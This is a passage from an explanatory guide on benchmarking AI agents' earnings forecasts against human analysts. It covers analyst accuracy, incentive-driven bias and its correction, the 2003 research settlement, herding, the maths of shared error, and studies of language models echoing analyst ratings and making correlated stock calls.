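By that arithmetic, the 22% to 25% rate of beating the best analyst in Wang and colleagues' study looks strangely high for models that trailed the typical analyst. Part of the explanation may be that some companies had only two or three forecasts, and another part is probably that analysts' forecasts bunch together. If ten analysts all forecast between $1.00 and $1.04 and a model says $1.20, the model beats all ten whenever the result is above $1.12 and loses to all ten whenever it is below $1.10. A model can therefore score well against the best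 analyst partly because its forecasts differ from the analysts', not only because they are accurate. Only 41.1% of the models' direct forecasts fell inside the analysts' range. When the researchers tied the forecasts to the consensus, that share rose to 59.5% and the rate of beating the best analyst fell by 7.4 percentage points, while the rate of beating the median barely moved.

Some analysts are more skilled than others, so a study can choose strong opponents for an AI agent in advance. Clement (1999) compared analysts with others covering the same company, so that covering a difficult company did not count against them. Analysts with more experience and larger employers were more accurate, and those who covered more companies and industries were less accurate.

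Experience is the most debated of these. Mikhail, Walther and Willis (1997), in *Do Security Analysts Improve Their Performance with Experience?*, tested whether forecasts improve with practice, measured by the number of quarters for which an analyst had already forecast a company's earnings. Their later paper, *The Effect of Experience on Security Analyst Underreaction* (2003), reports that analysts tend to respond too little to the last set of earnings and that those who have followed the company for longer do this less, which is one way experience could improve forecasts.

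Jacob, Lys and Neale (1999), however, found in *Expertise in Forecasting Performance of Security Analysts* that the benefit of repetition disappeared once they allowed for an analyst's aptitude for forecasting the particular company. Long-serving analysts may be accurate because the inaccurate ones have left. *Does Forecast Accuracy Matter to Security Analysts?* (1999), also by Mikhail, Walther and Willis, supports this explanation. It found that analysts' departures were linked to their accuracy relative to peers, but found no link with absolute accuracy. More recently, Xue and colleagues compared each analyst team with its own record and also found that years spent following a company made no detectable difference to accuracy, though this was a side result in a study of something else.

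For a tester the cause matters less than whether past accuracy predicts future accuracy, which it seems to do to some extent. The evidence on aptitude also suggests ranking analysts company by company, because someone who understands airlines may be mediocre on hotels. A workable procedure would be:

1. For each company, list the analysts who have forecast at least eight of the last twelve quarters.
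2. Divide each analyst's error by the average error of everyone covering that company in that quarter, and average the results. A score of 0.8 means errors 20% smaller than the group's.
3. Name the top three before the test starts and average their forecasts.
4. Name a reserve for each, since analysts change jobs.

The three chosen analysts will do somewhat worse than their past records. If half of an analyst's 20% advantage was luck, the advantage next year should be about 10%. Combining three forecasts also cancels less error than combining twenty, so the chosen three may be less accurate than the full consensus. The tester can run the procedure on earlier years to see which baseline is more accurate, and should choose one before the AI makes any forecasts.

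### Human accuracy changes over time

The 16.4% error that Fried and Givoly measured in the 1970s cannot serve as a benchmark for an AI in 2026. Myring and Wrege (2009), in *Analysts’ Earnings Forecast Accuracy And Activity*, found that annual forecasts became more accurate, timely and frequent between 1984 and 2006.

*Has Earnings Forecast Accuracy Improved in the AI Era?* (2026) gives more recent figures, covering quarterly results up to 2025. For S&P 500 companies, the consensus missed by an average of 0.25% of the share price in 2015–19, 0.32% in the pandemic years of 2020–22 and 0.22% in 2023–25. An AI with an average error of 0.28% would have beaten the consensus in 2020–22 but lost to it in the other two periods.

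The paper does not credit AI with the improvement, and there are other possible explanations. Business became more predictable after the pandemic. The average share price in the sample also nearly doubled between the first and last periods, so the same miss in cents became a smaller percentage of the price. The sample also contains only companies that were still in the index at the end of 2025. In the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, the average error fell but the median rose from 0.27% to 0.42%, so the typical forecast did not clearly improve.

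It is safest to score the analysts on the same quarters and with the same formula as the AI, because an error rate taken from an older paper comes from different people forecasting a different economy.

### When the analysts use AI too

Those analysts now have AI too. Joachim Klement, who writes about investing, says in *The upside of AI for investment analysis* (2026) that practically all investment analysts use it daily. His claim is one practitioner's impression, and 58% of the professional analysts in a 2025 survey cited by Xue and colleagues were reluctant to adopt generative AI in their research. Still, a tester in late 2026 should assume that many forecasts credited to humans had some help from AI.

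It is not obvious whether AI help makes analysts more accurate. Xue and colleagues studied a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions for some people and not others, much as a researcher would. In December 2023 FactSet launched Mercury, an AI assistant that answers questions from FactSet's financial data and draws charts, and gave it to existing subscribers at no extra cost. The researchers gathered 46,853 report-company pairs from US analysts' reports published between January 2022 and October 2024. They compared the change after the launch in reports that cited FactSet with the change in other reports, allowing for differences between companies, analysts and brokers.

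The FactSet reports became richer, with 26% more sources, 24% more topics and 21% more methods of analysis. They were also more likely to appear within three days of a company's results. But their forecasts became less accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts for the same company, by 0.157 of the usual spread in errors. If analysts' errors on a company typically differ by about 10 cents, that is roughly 1.6 cents of added error relative to other analysts.

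The loss was concentrated among busy analysts. It was 0.205 on days when an analyst revised forecasts for two or more companies, and too small to distinguish from zero on quieter days. Analysts who covered many companies or worked in small teams showed the same pattern, although the statistical evidence for the contrast was weak in two of the three comparisons. The researchers think the tool supplied more material than busy people could check. Their random forest supports this explanation, because it used the same inputs, is unaffected by workload, and did not become less accurate on the FactSet reports.

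One reason for caution is that the researchers could see that a report cited FactSet but not whether its author had used Mercury. The share of reports citing FactSet rose from about 25% to nearly 50%, so the later group may include different kinds of analyst. Analysts in the comparison group may also have been using ChatGPT, and the tools of early 2024 were much weaker than today's. The accuracy score is relative to other analysts, so it cannot measure whether the whole profession improved. The paper contrasts its result with a study of Italy's one-month ban on ChatGPT, which found that access to the tool had improved analysts' accuracy.

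Giving analysts AI could therefore make the baseline harder or easier to beat. Suppose an agent's average error is 5.4% and the tester has set a margin of half a percentage point. The agent beats analysts working without AI, whose error is 6.0%. If AI helps the analysts and lowers their error to 4.8%, the agent misses the margin. If AI overloads them, as it seems to have done to the busy FactSet users, and their error rises to 6.3%, the agent wins by more than before. Reporting only that "the AI beat human analysts" leaves out whether those analysts used AI and whether it helped or overloaded them.

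Analysts who work without AI are now hard to find. A tester can go back to forecasts made before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but a current model's training data may include the results from those years. A bank could instead run a trial in which a randomly chosen half of its analysts work without AI for two quarters. But banks have little reason to handicap their own staff, and few would publish the result.

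For most purposes it is better to accept AI-assisted analysts as the baseline and explain what matching them means. An investor deciding whether to pay for analysts' research wants to know how an agent compares with the forecasts on sale today, whatever help the analysts had. If the agent matches them, it does as well alone as people working with competing AI tools. That could happen because the people add no accuracy, or because they publish something close to what a similar AI told them, in which case the comparison is partly between two similar AIs.

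To help separate these cases, the tester can average the agent's forecast with the analysts' forecast for each company and score the average as a third forecast. If the average is clearly more accurate than the agent alone, the analysts are contributing information that the agent lacks. If it is no better, an investor who already has the agent would gain little accuracy by paying for the analysts' numbers, though their service may have other value.

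The claim about Agent X and Firm A in the opening section should therefore include another sentence: "Firm A's analysts may use any AI tools they like, and Firm A will list those tools when the test ends." If Firm A will not provide the list, the claim should instead include a note that the share of the analysts' work done by AI is unknown.

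## Correcting for analysts' incentives

Analysts don't always publish their best guess. Their employers sell services to the companies they cover, they rely on those companies' managers for information, and accuracy is only one of the things that advance their careers. If these pressures push the consensus away from what analysts expect, an AI agent can beat it without having any information the analysts lack. A tester can estimate the usual size and direction of the error in published forecasts, subtract it, and score the agent against both the original and adjusted forecasts.

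### Banks, trading and careers

When a company sells new shares, it usually pays an investment bank to underwrite the sale, which involves organizing the offering and finding buyers. The bank's analysts then tend to cover the shares. In a memo from the early 1990s, Morgan Stanley described a policy it wanted the whole firm to adopt: "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients". Michaely and Womack (1999) quote the memo in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* and report that analysts who helped win underwriting business could earn bonuses two to four times as large as those of colleagues who did not.

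Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, tested how such pressure affects published numbers. They studied listed US companies that sold more shares between 1989 and 1994. For each, they paired the last forecast by the lead underwriter's analyst before the sale with the forecast closest in time by an analyst whose bank had no underwriting tie to the company.

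| Published before the share sale | Underwriter's analyst | Unaffiliated analyst |
|---|---|---|
| EPS forecast for the current year, as a share of the stock price | 7.04% | 7.09% |
| EPS forecast for the next year, as a share of the stock price | 9.88% | 9.80% |
| Forecast of yearly earnings growth over five years | 21.3% | 20.7% |
| Average recommendation (1 = strong buy, 5 = strong sell) | 1.74 | 2.10 |
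| Share of recommendations that were hold or worse | 20% | 39% |

Analysts with and without banking ties made practically the same EPS forecasts, but their growth forecasts differed a little and their recommendations differed a lot. Lin and McNichols suggest that this is partly because bias is easier to detect in some of these than in others. Anyone can check an EPS forecast within a year, but checking a growth forecast takes five, and a recommendation often has no stated end date. A test of near-term EPS forecasts therefore needs little correction for banking ties, while a test of stock picks needs a lot.

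The gap in recommendations doesn't prove that bankers pressured analysts, because a company may hire the bank whose analyst already likes it. The underwriters' analysts were more favorable even three years before the sale, which fits that explanation. The gap had more than doubled by the final year before the sale, which could reflect either banker pressure or companies' choice of bank.

Michaely and Womack studied initial public offerings, where the money at stake is large and outsiders know least. Among 391 offerings in 1990 and 1991, they found 214 "buy" recommendations in the first year of trading. Over the next 12 months, shares that underwriters' analysts recommended did 5.3% worse than companies of similar size, and shares that other analysts recommended did 13.1% better. For 12 of 14 brokers, recommendations of companies they had not underwritten did better than recommendations of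 their own clients, so the gap doesn't come from weak banks doing most of the underwriting.

Two years of offerings is a small sample, however, and Lin and McNichols found no such difference in later returns for their established companies.

Besides banking, analysts face pressure to generate trading, because brokers earn commissions when clients trade. *Are Analysts Really Too Optimistic?* (Michel and Pandes, 2012) cites Jackson (2005), who found that optimistic analysts generated more trading, although concern for their reputations limited their optimism. It also cites Cowen, Groysberg and Healy (2006), who found that analysts at firms with underwriting business were less optimistic than analysts at firms without it. Working for a pure broker therefore doesn't guarantee that an analyst is neutral.

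Analysts' career prospects can also give them an incentive to be optimistic. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the analysts*, related US analysts' forecasts between 1983 and 2000 to their later job moves. Accurate forecasters were more likely to move up to a high-status firm, but among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than the consensus had better career outcomes. When analysts covered companies their own employer had underwritten, their job moves depended less on accuracy and more on optimism.

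A high forecast can still be accurate. Michel and Pandes sorted companies by how far analysts' latest forecasts were above the average of the past three months. The consensus was about 30% more accurate for the top fifth than for the bottom fifth, and the top fifth's shares returned 11.2% more a year. Forecasts that have just risen often contain fresh news, and a tester who marked down every forecast higher than its neighbors would discard that news. The correction should depend on how a whole class of forecasts has turned out in the past.

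### Forecasts that companies can beat

van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2023), in *Man versus Machine Learning*, measured the size of the error for US companies from 1986 to 2019. The consensus was too high on average at every horizon, and at two years it was too high by more than a quarter of the earnings that companies went on to report.

| How far ahead | Average forecast of EPS | Average reported EPS | Forecast too high by |
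|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | $0.319 | $0.291 | 10% |
| Two quarters | $0.376 | $0.323 | 16% |
| Three quarters | $0.413 | $0.341 | 21% |
| One year | $1.320 | $1.167 | 13% |
| Two years | $1.771 | $1.387 | 28% |

Yet for years, roughly three-quarters of S&P 500 companies have reported quarterly EPS above the consensus, as Microsoft did in both July and October 2026. If forecasts were as likely to be too low as too high, about half would beat it. An AI agent that predicted "beat" for every company in the index would be right about three times in four, so a vendor who advertises 75% accuracy at predicting beats and misses may have an agent with no forecasting skill.

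Part of the explanation is the walk-down, in which analysts start the year with high forecasts and lower them until the company can beat them. Beating expectations puts a company in a good position to sell shares. In *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004) found that the pattern was strongest where the company, or its managers personally, sold shares after the results.

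Analysts gain too. Ke and Yu (2006) found that analysts whose earnings forecasts started high and finished low were more accurate and less likely to lose their jobs. They attribute the greater accuracy to managers sharing more information with analysts who please them. The result held whether or not the analyst's employer had an investment bank, so rules that separate research from banking would not remove it.

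*Career Concerns of Banking Analysts* reports the same habit among analysts who cover banks. They were relatively optimistic early in the year and pessimistic later about banks that might hire them, but not about other companies.

Some of the walk-down may not be a favor. One explanation Tyler Jensen lists from other researchers is that some earnings are hard to forecast. If a factory burns down after an analyst makes a forecast in January, the analyst will honestly cut it in June. Jensen also notes that most of the evidence concerns the consensus forecast, although researchers often use it to explain what individual analysts do.

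Analysts can keep a forecast low and still tell their clients the truth. Research publicized by Washington University in St. Louis found that analysts put good news into the text of their reports and into higher target prices while leaving the EPS forecast low enough to beat. Kaplan, one of the researchers, pointed out that outsiders who see only the forecast get a skewed picture. An AI agent that reads the full reports could therefore beat the consensus forecast by repeating what the analysts had already written.

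The walk-down makes most forecasts slightly too low just before results, whereas the one-quarter average in the table is too high. This can happen when a few companies miss by a lot. If nine companies beat their forecasts by 2 cents and a tenth, hit by a large loss, misses by 40, the average forecast is 2.2 cents too high.

Subtracting the average error of 2.2 cents from every forecast makes the nine good forecasts worse and raises the total miss from 58 cents to 75.6. Subtracting the median error instead, which means adding 2 cents to every forecast, lowers the total to 42. The median is the right choice when the test scores the size of each miss, and the mean when it scores squared misses.

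### The 2003 settlement and the rules that remain

Regulators acted on the banking conflict after the dot-com crash. In 2003 a federal court approved a $1.4 billion settlement with ten investment firms and two individuals, according to the SEC's *Federal Court Approves Global Research Analyst Settlement*. Two more banks joined the settlement in 2004. According to a note by the law firm Freshfields, *SEC Retires Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), the terms included barriers between analysts and bankers, standard disclosures and money for independent research. Bankers and analysts could talk only with a chaperone present.

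Two studies suggest that the reforms partly worked. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that analysts with banking ties to a company were no longer more likely than other analysts to issue optimistic ratings, but were still reluctant to issue negative ones. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) found that the bias fell substantially at the banks in the settlement but persisted at the others.

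The settlement's terms no longer bind the banks. On 5 December 2025, the SEC agreed to end the remaining terms, subject to court approval (*Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025). A judge granted the request in the Morgan Stanley case on 16 December (NYU Law case record, *Defendant Name*, 2025). Robert Cook confirms in *Time to Move On* that the court approved the changes.

Cook runs FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, and argues that its Rule 2241 now serves the settlement's purpose. The rule covers over 250 firms that the settlement did not. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-30* (2015) sets out the rule's main requirements. Bankers may not review draft reports, supervise analysts or influence their pay. Firms may not pay analysts for contributions to banking deals, and analysts may not pitch for those deals.

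Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected in the Wall Street Journal to removing the chaperones. Cook replies that analysts at several settlement banks broke the rules on soliciting business in 2014 despite the chaperones, and that FINRA punished them under its own rules. Corwin and colleagues' result partly supports Levitt, since general conflict rules already applied to the banks where the bias persisted. The rules may change again, because FINRA's agenda for October 2026 lists "streamlining" the research rules as a priority, though FINRA had not yet filed a proposal.

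Because the settlement has ended, recommendations from 2026 onward may not behave like those of the previous twenty years, so a correction estimated on the old data needs checking against the new. EPS forecasts are less of a concern because banking ties hardly affected them even in the 1990s. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, summarizes a study of 3,000 analysts from 1994 to 2003 that found no systematic link between business conflicts and bias in quarterly EPS forecasts, although conflicts from the brokerage business did raise long-term forecasts.

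Rule 2241 also requires every research report that carries a rating to disclose what percentage of the firm's ratings are buys, holds and sells, so the tester can rank each rating within its own firm. If a broker rates 62% of its companies "buy", 33% "hold" and 5% "sell", a "hold" puts a company in the bottom 38%, so scoring it as neutral would be a mistake. Lin and McNichols found that investors had worked this out, because share prices fell more after a "hold" from an underwriter's analyst than after one from an outsider.

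### Building the corrected consensus

Professional investors already correct for analysts' predictable errors. If one analyst forecasts earnings 3 cents too low every quarter and another misses by 2 cents, sometimes high and sometimes low, the second is more accurate, but a client who knows the first analyst's bias can add 3 cents and be exactly right. *Analyst Forecast Consistency* reports that consistent analysts were less likely to be demoted and more likely to win All-Star status, and that analysts deliberately set forecasts low to become more consistent.

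A tester can apply the same idea to the consensus.

1. **Collect past forecasts and results.** Use the consensus as it stood on each past date, and record forecast minus reported EPS on the same accounting basis. Divide by the share price, so that companies of different sizes are comparable.
2. **Group them by horizon and company type.** A forecast made a week before the results belongs in a different group from one made a year before. Van Binsbergen and colleagues found more optimism for small companies, for those with volatile shares and for those whose shares had been falling, so size and volatility are sensible types to start with.
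3. **Find the typical error in each group, using only results already public on the forecast date.** This is easy to get wrong for long horizons. A tester correcting a two-year forecast today can learn only from forecasts that are themselves more than two years old.
4. **Combine thin groups.** If a group has only a dozen past forecasts, its typical error is mostly luck, and it should join the nearest larger group.
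5. **Subtract the typical error from the new consensus.** In symbols, the corrected forecast is *c* − *p* × *b*, where *c* is the consensus, *p* is the share price and *b* is the group's typical past error as a share of price. If past forecasts were too low, *b* is negative and the correction raises the forecast.
6. **Try the rule on earlier years, then freeze it** before the agent makes any forecasts.
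7. **Score the agent against the raw consensus and the corrected one, and publish both results.**

The procedure doesn't depend on why the forecasts were wrong. A recurring error is just as easy to subtract whether it comes from an honest mistake or from favoring a client. Van Binsbergen and colleagues take no position on the cause.

In an invented example, five large, steady companies, each with a share price of $100, report in the same quarter, and the tester takes the consensus a week before. Over the previous eight quarters, the consensus for companies of this type was typically too low by 3, 5, 4, 2, 6, 4, 3 and 5 cents, an average of 4. The corrected consensus is therefore the raw figure plus 4 cents.

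| Company | Raw consensus | Corrected consensus | AI agent | Reported EPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.00 | $1.04 | $1.02 | $1.05 |
| B | $2.00 | $2.04 | $2.03 | $2.06 |
| C | $0.80 | $0.84 | $0.82 | $0.83 |
| D | $1.50 | $1.54 | $1.52 | $1.48 |
| E | $1.20 | $1.24 | $1.22 | $1.25 |
| **Average miss** | **4.2 cents** | **2.2 cents** | **2.8 cents** | |

The agent's average error is a third smaller than the raw consensus's but about a quarter larger than that of a rule that adds 4 cents to every consensus forecast. Each of the agent's forecasts is 2 or 3 cents above the consensus, even the one for company D, the only one of the five that fell short. The agent may therefore have learned only that companies usually beat forecasts.

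(Five companies in one quarter are far too few for a real test, where the gap between 2.8 and 2.2 could easily be luck.)

Corrections can fail, though. Van Binsbergen and colleagues found that analysts' optimism rose sharply during the dot-com bubble and again during the financial crisis. If a recession had hit in the quarter above and all five companies had reported earnings 3 cents below the consensus, adding 4 cents would have raised the average miss from 3 cents to 7. This is why the procedure includes step 6 and runs the test over several quarters.

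Even when the correction works, the gain can be small. In van Binsbergen and colleagues' data, the average error at one quarter is 2.8 cents, which accounts for only about 1% of the consensus's mean squared error. At two years, the average error accounts for about 7%. The rest is error that differs from company to company, which a flat adjustment cannot remove. To reduce some of this error, the researchers used a random forest, retrained every month on recent data, with the consensus among its inputs. Its squared error was about 6% lower than the consensus's at both one quarter and two years. Linear formulas did no better than the analysts. A tester who finds that a simple correction doesn't help on past data should report that and keep the raw consensus as the main baseline.

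The tester should also let the vendor correct the agent, using the same past data and before the test starts. Otherwise, the vendor might object that only the humans were corrected. For example, if the agent's past estimates for small companies were too high, the vendor could lower its new ones.

### When beating the raw consensus is enough

The correction can't recover forecasts that nobody published. Lin and McNichols cite evidence that analysts prefer to cover companies they like, so the most pessimistic opinions may never enter the consensus. Van Binsbergen and colleagues cite work by Scherbina, who found that bad earnings surprises tended to follow when many analysts stopped updating their forecasts. An agent that noticed the missing updates and lowered its forecast would be using skill, and this would still show in a comparison with the corrected consensus, because the adjustment is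 the same for every company in a group.

Investors see the raw consensus, and many seem to act on it. Van Binsbergen and colleagues sorted shares each month by how far analysts' forecasts exceeded the random forest's. The fifth with the least optimistic forecasts earned an average of 1.32% a month, while the fifth with the most optimistic lost 0.14%. If investors had adjusted for the bias, the gap should have been much smaller. Companies with the most inflated forecasts were also more likely to issue new shares, presumably because their managers could tell that the shares were overpriced.

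An agent that beats the raw consensus, but not one corrected for analysts' incentives, can still help someone who would otherwise rely on the raw figure, such as a private investor looking up forecasts on a free website. Its makers could fairly advertise that its forecasts came closer to reported earnings than the published consensus did, but not that it understands companies better than analysts do, because the analysts may have known as much and published different forecasts.

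Whether the agent is worth paying for is a separate question. In the example, switching from the raw consensus to the agent brings an investor's estimate for each company 1.4 cents closer to the true figure. Adding 4 cents to the raw consensus is free and brings the estimate 2 cents closer.

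## Measuring herding and copying

Correcting for analysts' incentives removes the consensus's usual error, but not the errors that analysts share on one company in one quarter. They may share an error because they read the same documents or because they watch one another. Economists call it herding when an analyst moves a forecast towards other people's for reasons other than new information. An AI agent that reads analysts' forecasts can also move its own towards theirs, and part of its accuracy then comes from the analysts it is being compared with.

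### Why analysts might stay close together

*Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior* (Trueman, 1994) models analysts whose clients judge their ability by their forecasts. A weak analyst can look stronger by publishing a forecast close to those already published, even when the analyst's own information points elsewhere. The model also predicts that analysts' forecasts will stay too close to prior expectations.

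Analysts' careers give them a similar reason to herd. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts and, at equal accuracy, over forecasts far from the consensus. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) reports strong herding after analysts change employer, with no significant overall effect on their accuracy.

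### Do analysts really herd?

Similar forecasts are weak evidence of herding or copying, because analysts who read the same press release should reach similar numbers independently. Researchers have tried several ways to separate these from the effect of shared information.

Welch (2000) found that each analyst's buy or sell recommendation influenced the next two analysts' recommendations. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, classified an earnings forecast as bold if it was above both the analyst's own previous forecast and the consensus, or below both, and as herding otherwise. If an analyst had previously forecast $1.00 and the consensus was $1.04, a new forecast of $1.07 or $0.98 would be bold and $1.02 would be herding. Bold forecasts were more accurate, and they came more often from analysts who were experienced, had been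 accurate before and worked for large brokers.

Broker size seems to have the opposite effect on recommendations. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, found more herding at larger brokerages. They also found that share prices react more strongly when an analyst's new rating moves away from the consensus than when it moves closer, so investors seem to discount ratings that follow other analysts.

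*Do Financial Analysts Herd?* uses broker mergers, which change how many analysts cover a company for reasons largely unrelated to the company. If analysts want their forecasts to be close to one another's, the forecasts should bunch more tightly as the number of analysts rises. The paper found strong evidence of this in the I/B/E/S data.

Cohn and Juergens (2014), in *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other's Forecasts?*, tried to separate analysts' influence on each other from news that reaches them all at once. When one analyst issued a forecast above another's latest, the second raised theirs by 0.21 to 0.36 cents for each cent of difference. Cohn and Juergens found no evidence that career worries drive herding.

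*Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) contradicts this evidence. It found that analysts move away from the consensus in the direction of their private information, but go too far. Its test relies on the fact that an unbiased forecast should turn out too high about as often as too low, whichever side of the consensus it is on. Suppose the consensus is $1.00 and an analyst says $1.10. If the analyst is holding back, the company will report more than $1.10 over half the time; if the analyst is exaggerating, it will usually report less. The test averages how often forecasts above the consensus turn out too high and how often forecasts below it turn out too low. General optimism raises the first rate and lowers the second, so it largely cancels out.

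These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies define herding differently. An analyst can move a forecast a third of a cent towards a rival's and still end up further from the consensus than the evidence justifies. Recommendations are also a different product from forecasts. Testers still can't safely assume either that analysts herd or that they don't.

### What shared errors do to an average

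Whether analysts herd matters to a tester mainly because it affects how much the consensus gains from averaging.

Let each analyst's error (forecast minus result) have variance *V*, and let any two analysts' errors have correlation *r*, so that their covariance is *rV*. The mean of *N* forecasts has an error equal to the mean of the *N* errors. Its variance adds up *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances and divides by *N*²:

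[*NV* + *N*(*N* − 1)*rV*] ÷ *N*² = *rV* + (1 − *r*)*V*/*N*

More analysts shrink the term with *N* underneath. They do nothing to *rV*, the error that everyone shares.

Nobody can observe *r* directly, but Barron, Kim and colleagues (1998), in *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment*, showed how to estimate it from two things a tester can measure. One is *D*, the expected dispersion, meaning the variance of the forecasts around their own mean. Shared error moves every forecast equally, so *D* contains only the part that differs between analysts, (1 − *r*)*V*. The other is *SE*, the expected squared error of the mean forecast, which by the formula above is *rV* + *D*/*N*. Rearranging gives *rV* = *SE* − *D*/*N* and *V* = *SE* − *D*/*N* + *D*, so:

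*r* = (*SE* − *D*/*N*) ÷ (*SE* − *D*/*N* + *D*)

If ten analysts have *D* = 0.0004 and *SE* = 0.0016, in dollars squared, then *D*/*N* is 0.00004, the shared part is 0.00156 and *V* is 0.00196. The correlation is 0.00156 ÷ 0.00196, or about 0.80. The square root of *V* gives a typical error of 4.4 cents for one analyst, and the square root of *SE* gives 4.0 cents for the mean. If the ten analysts' errors had been independent, the mean would have missed by about 1.4 cents. The mean of the ten is therefore about as accurate as the mean of 1.2 independent forecasters with the same typical error. The mean of a thousand analysts with the same correlation would still miss by about 3.95 cents.

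The estimate needs many company-quarters, because in a single quarter the consensus might be exactly right by luck, and the formula would then give a negative correlation. Before averaging *D* and *SE* across them, the tester should scale forecasts and results by share price, as for the corrected consensus, and remove the average bias, which would otherwise inflate *V*.

The correlation also changes as results approach. Barron and colleagues cite work by Byard, who used their method to estimate that the private share of analysts' information rose from 20% a year before annual results to 56% just before them. If all analysts are equally well informed, *r* is the public share, so it falls from 0.80 to 0.44 over the year. Averaging forecasts therefore improves accuracy much more in the last weeks than a year out.

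A high *r* doesn't prove herding. In Barron and colleagues' model, every analyst combines public information with private research in the best possible way, and their errors still correlate because they share the same imperfect public information. They leave open how herding would affect their measures, but their model can give a rough idea. The worked figures above fit public information that is typically off by 5.0 cents and private research that is typically off by 9.8 cents. To make the most accurate forecast, an analyst would then put about 20% of the weight on private research. Here is what happens if all ten analysts give it less or more weight.

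| Weight on own research | One analyst's typical miss | Typical miss of the mean of ten | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (herding) | 4.6 cents | 4.5 cents | 0.95 |
| 20% (most accurate for one analyst) | 4.4 cents | 4.0 cents | 0.80 |
| 40% (overshooting) | 4.9 cents | 3.2 cents | 0.37 |

Overshooting makes each analyst less accurate but the consensus more accurate, because it puts more private research into the average, where the individual mistakes cancel. An AI agent that typically misses by 4.3 cents would beat the individual analyst in all three rows but would beat the consensus only if the analysts herd. If Bernhardt and colleagues are right that analysts overshoot, beating a single analyst is less impressive than it looks, and beating the consensus is harder.

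An experiment with real forecasters found a similar trade-off. Estimize is a website where professionals, students and other amateurs forecast earnings. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2015) first used the site's records of who had looked at other people's forecasts. Users who had looked were individually more accurate, by about 0.3 cents. But for 62% of company results, the average forecast of users who hadn't looked was more accurate than the average forecast of those who had.

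Because users choose whether to look at others' forecasts, Da and Huang then worked with Estimize to hide those forecasts from randomly chosen users. They matched each blind forecast with one made at about the same time by someone who could see the others. The blind consensus was more accurate for 62 of 103 results. Luck alone would produce a difference that large about one time in forty, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence. It convinced Estimize, which in November 2015 began hiding the consensus from all users until they had made a forecast.

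### When the AI has read the analysts

The proposed test of Agent X barred the agent from using analysts' estimates so that it couldn't pass by repeating them. This ban is hard to enforce because an agent with a search tool can find the consensus in almost any news story about upcoming results. Starting from the consensus made Wang and colleagues' models less accurate, but an agent that makes only tiny adjustments to it will be about as accurate as the analysts, and evaluators won't be able to tell why from its score.

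In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) measured how far language models follow analysts' opinions. They collected 8,868 analysts' reports from Yahoo Finance, each opening with a sentence that rates the share bullish, neutral or bearish. They asked each model to give its own rating after it read one of three versions of a report: the original, one without the opening sentence, or one with a false rating in that sentence's place.

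| Model | Matched the analyst, real rating shown | Matched the analyst, rating removed | Matched the false rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.6% | 87.4% | 33.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.6% | 79.5% | 35.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.4% | 78.8% | 60.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 97.6% | 87.6% | 11.5% |

The high agreement without the rating is less striking than it looks, because the analyst who chose the rating also wrote the rest of the report, and a program that always printed "bullish" would have agreed with 72% of the ratings.

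The false ratings are better evidence. Without a rating, GPT-5 disagreed with the analyst on 12.6% of reports. Even if it had reached the false rating by itself every time it disagreed, that would explain only 12.6 points of its 33.5% match with the false ratings. The false sentence therefore seems to have changed its answer on at least a fifth of the reports, although several pages of analysis pointed the other way. The same calculation gives no sign that Gemma 7B, an older and much smaller model, followed false ratings. The average match with the false rating across all the models was about 38%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and today's may be harder to sway.

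Hu and Zhao also checked the ratings against later share returns. The analysts were right about 33% of the time, and most models that saw the real rating were right 32% to 34% of the time. Hu and Zhao had sorted returns so that 30% of cases were bullish, 30% bearish and 40% neutral. Answering "neutral" every time would therefore have been right 40% of the time, more often than the analysts or any model. Because the analysts showed no skill on this task, matching them isn't evidence that the models have skill.

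### Asking several models, or one model several times

The formula for shared error also applies if a vendor builds an AI consensus by averaging several models or several runs. Suppose one run of an agent typically misses by 5 cents and the errors of any two runs have a correlation of 0.9. The mean of ten runs would miss by about 4.8 cents, and adding more runs would never bring it below 4.7. A correlation this high is likely because the runs use the same model and mostly find the same documents. Close agreement between the runs shows only that *D* is small and does not measure the error they share.

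Models from different companies can make nearly identical calls. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, recorded daily Buy and Sell calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. When all three made a call on the same stock on the same day, all three calls were Buy 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after the market had fallen. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.96, which makes the three equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority call was right 59.9% of the time over about the next trading month, compared with the 64.9% that would have been expected from three independent voters of the same average accuracy.

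That correlation is partly built into the task. When three models all rate a share Buy, they will all be right if it rises and all wrong if it doesn't, however different their reasoning. The sample is also selective, because Zhang didn't count Holds as calls. All three models made a call on only 189 stock-days, while Claude made 1,109 calls. For nearly all of DeepSeek's 205 Sells, at least one other model made no call. The models therefore disagreed more often than one would infer from the 97% figure, but the disagreements were between Hold and Sell rather than Buy and Sell.

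The result still matters for anyone who combines Buy and Sell calls, because taking a vote among models that nearly always output Buy adds almost nothing to using one of them. It is weaker evidence about earnings forecasts, where three models' forecasts can all be too high by different amounts. A tester can settle the question for earnings forecasts by estimating *r* from the models' own forecasts.

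### Two tests for copying

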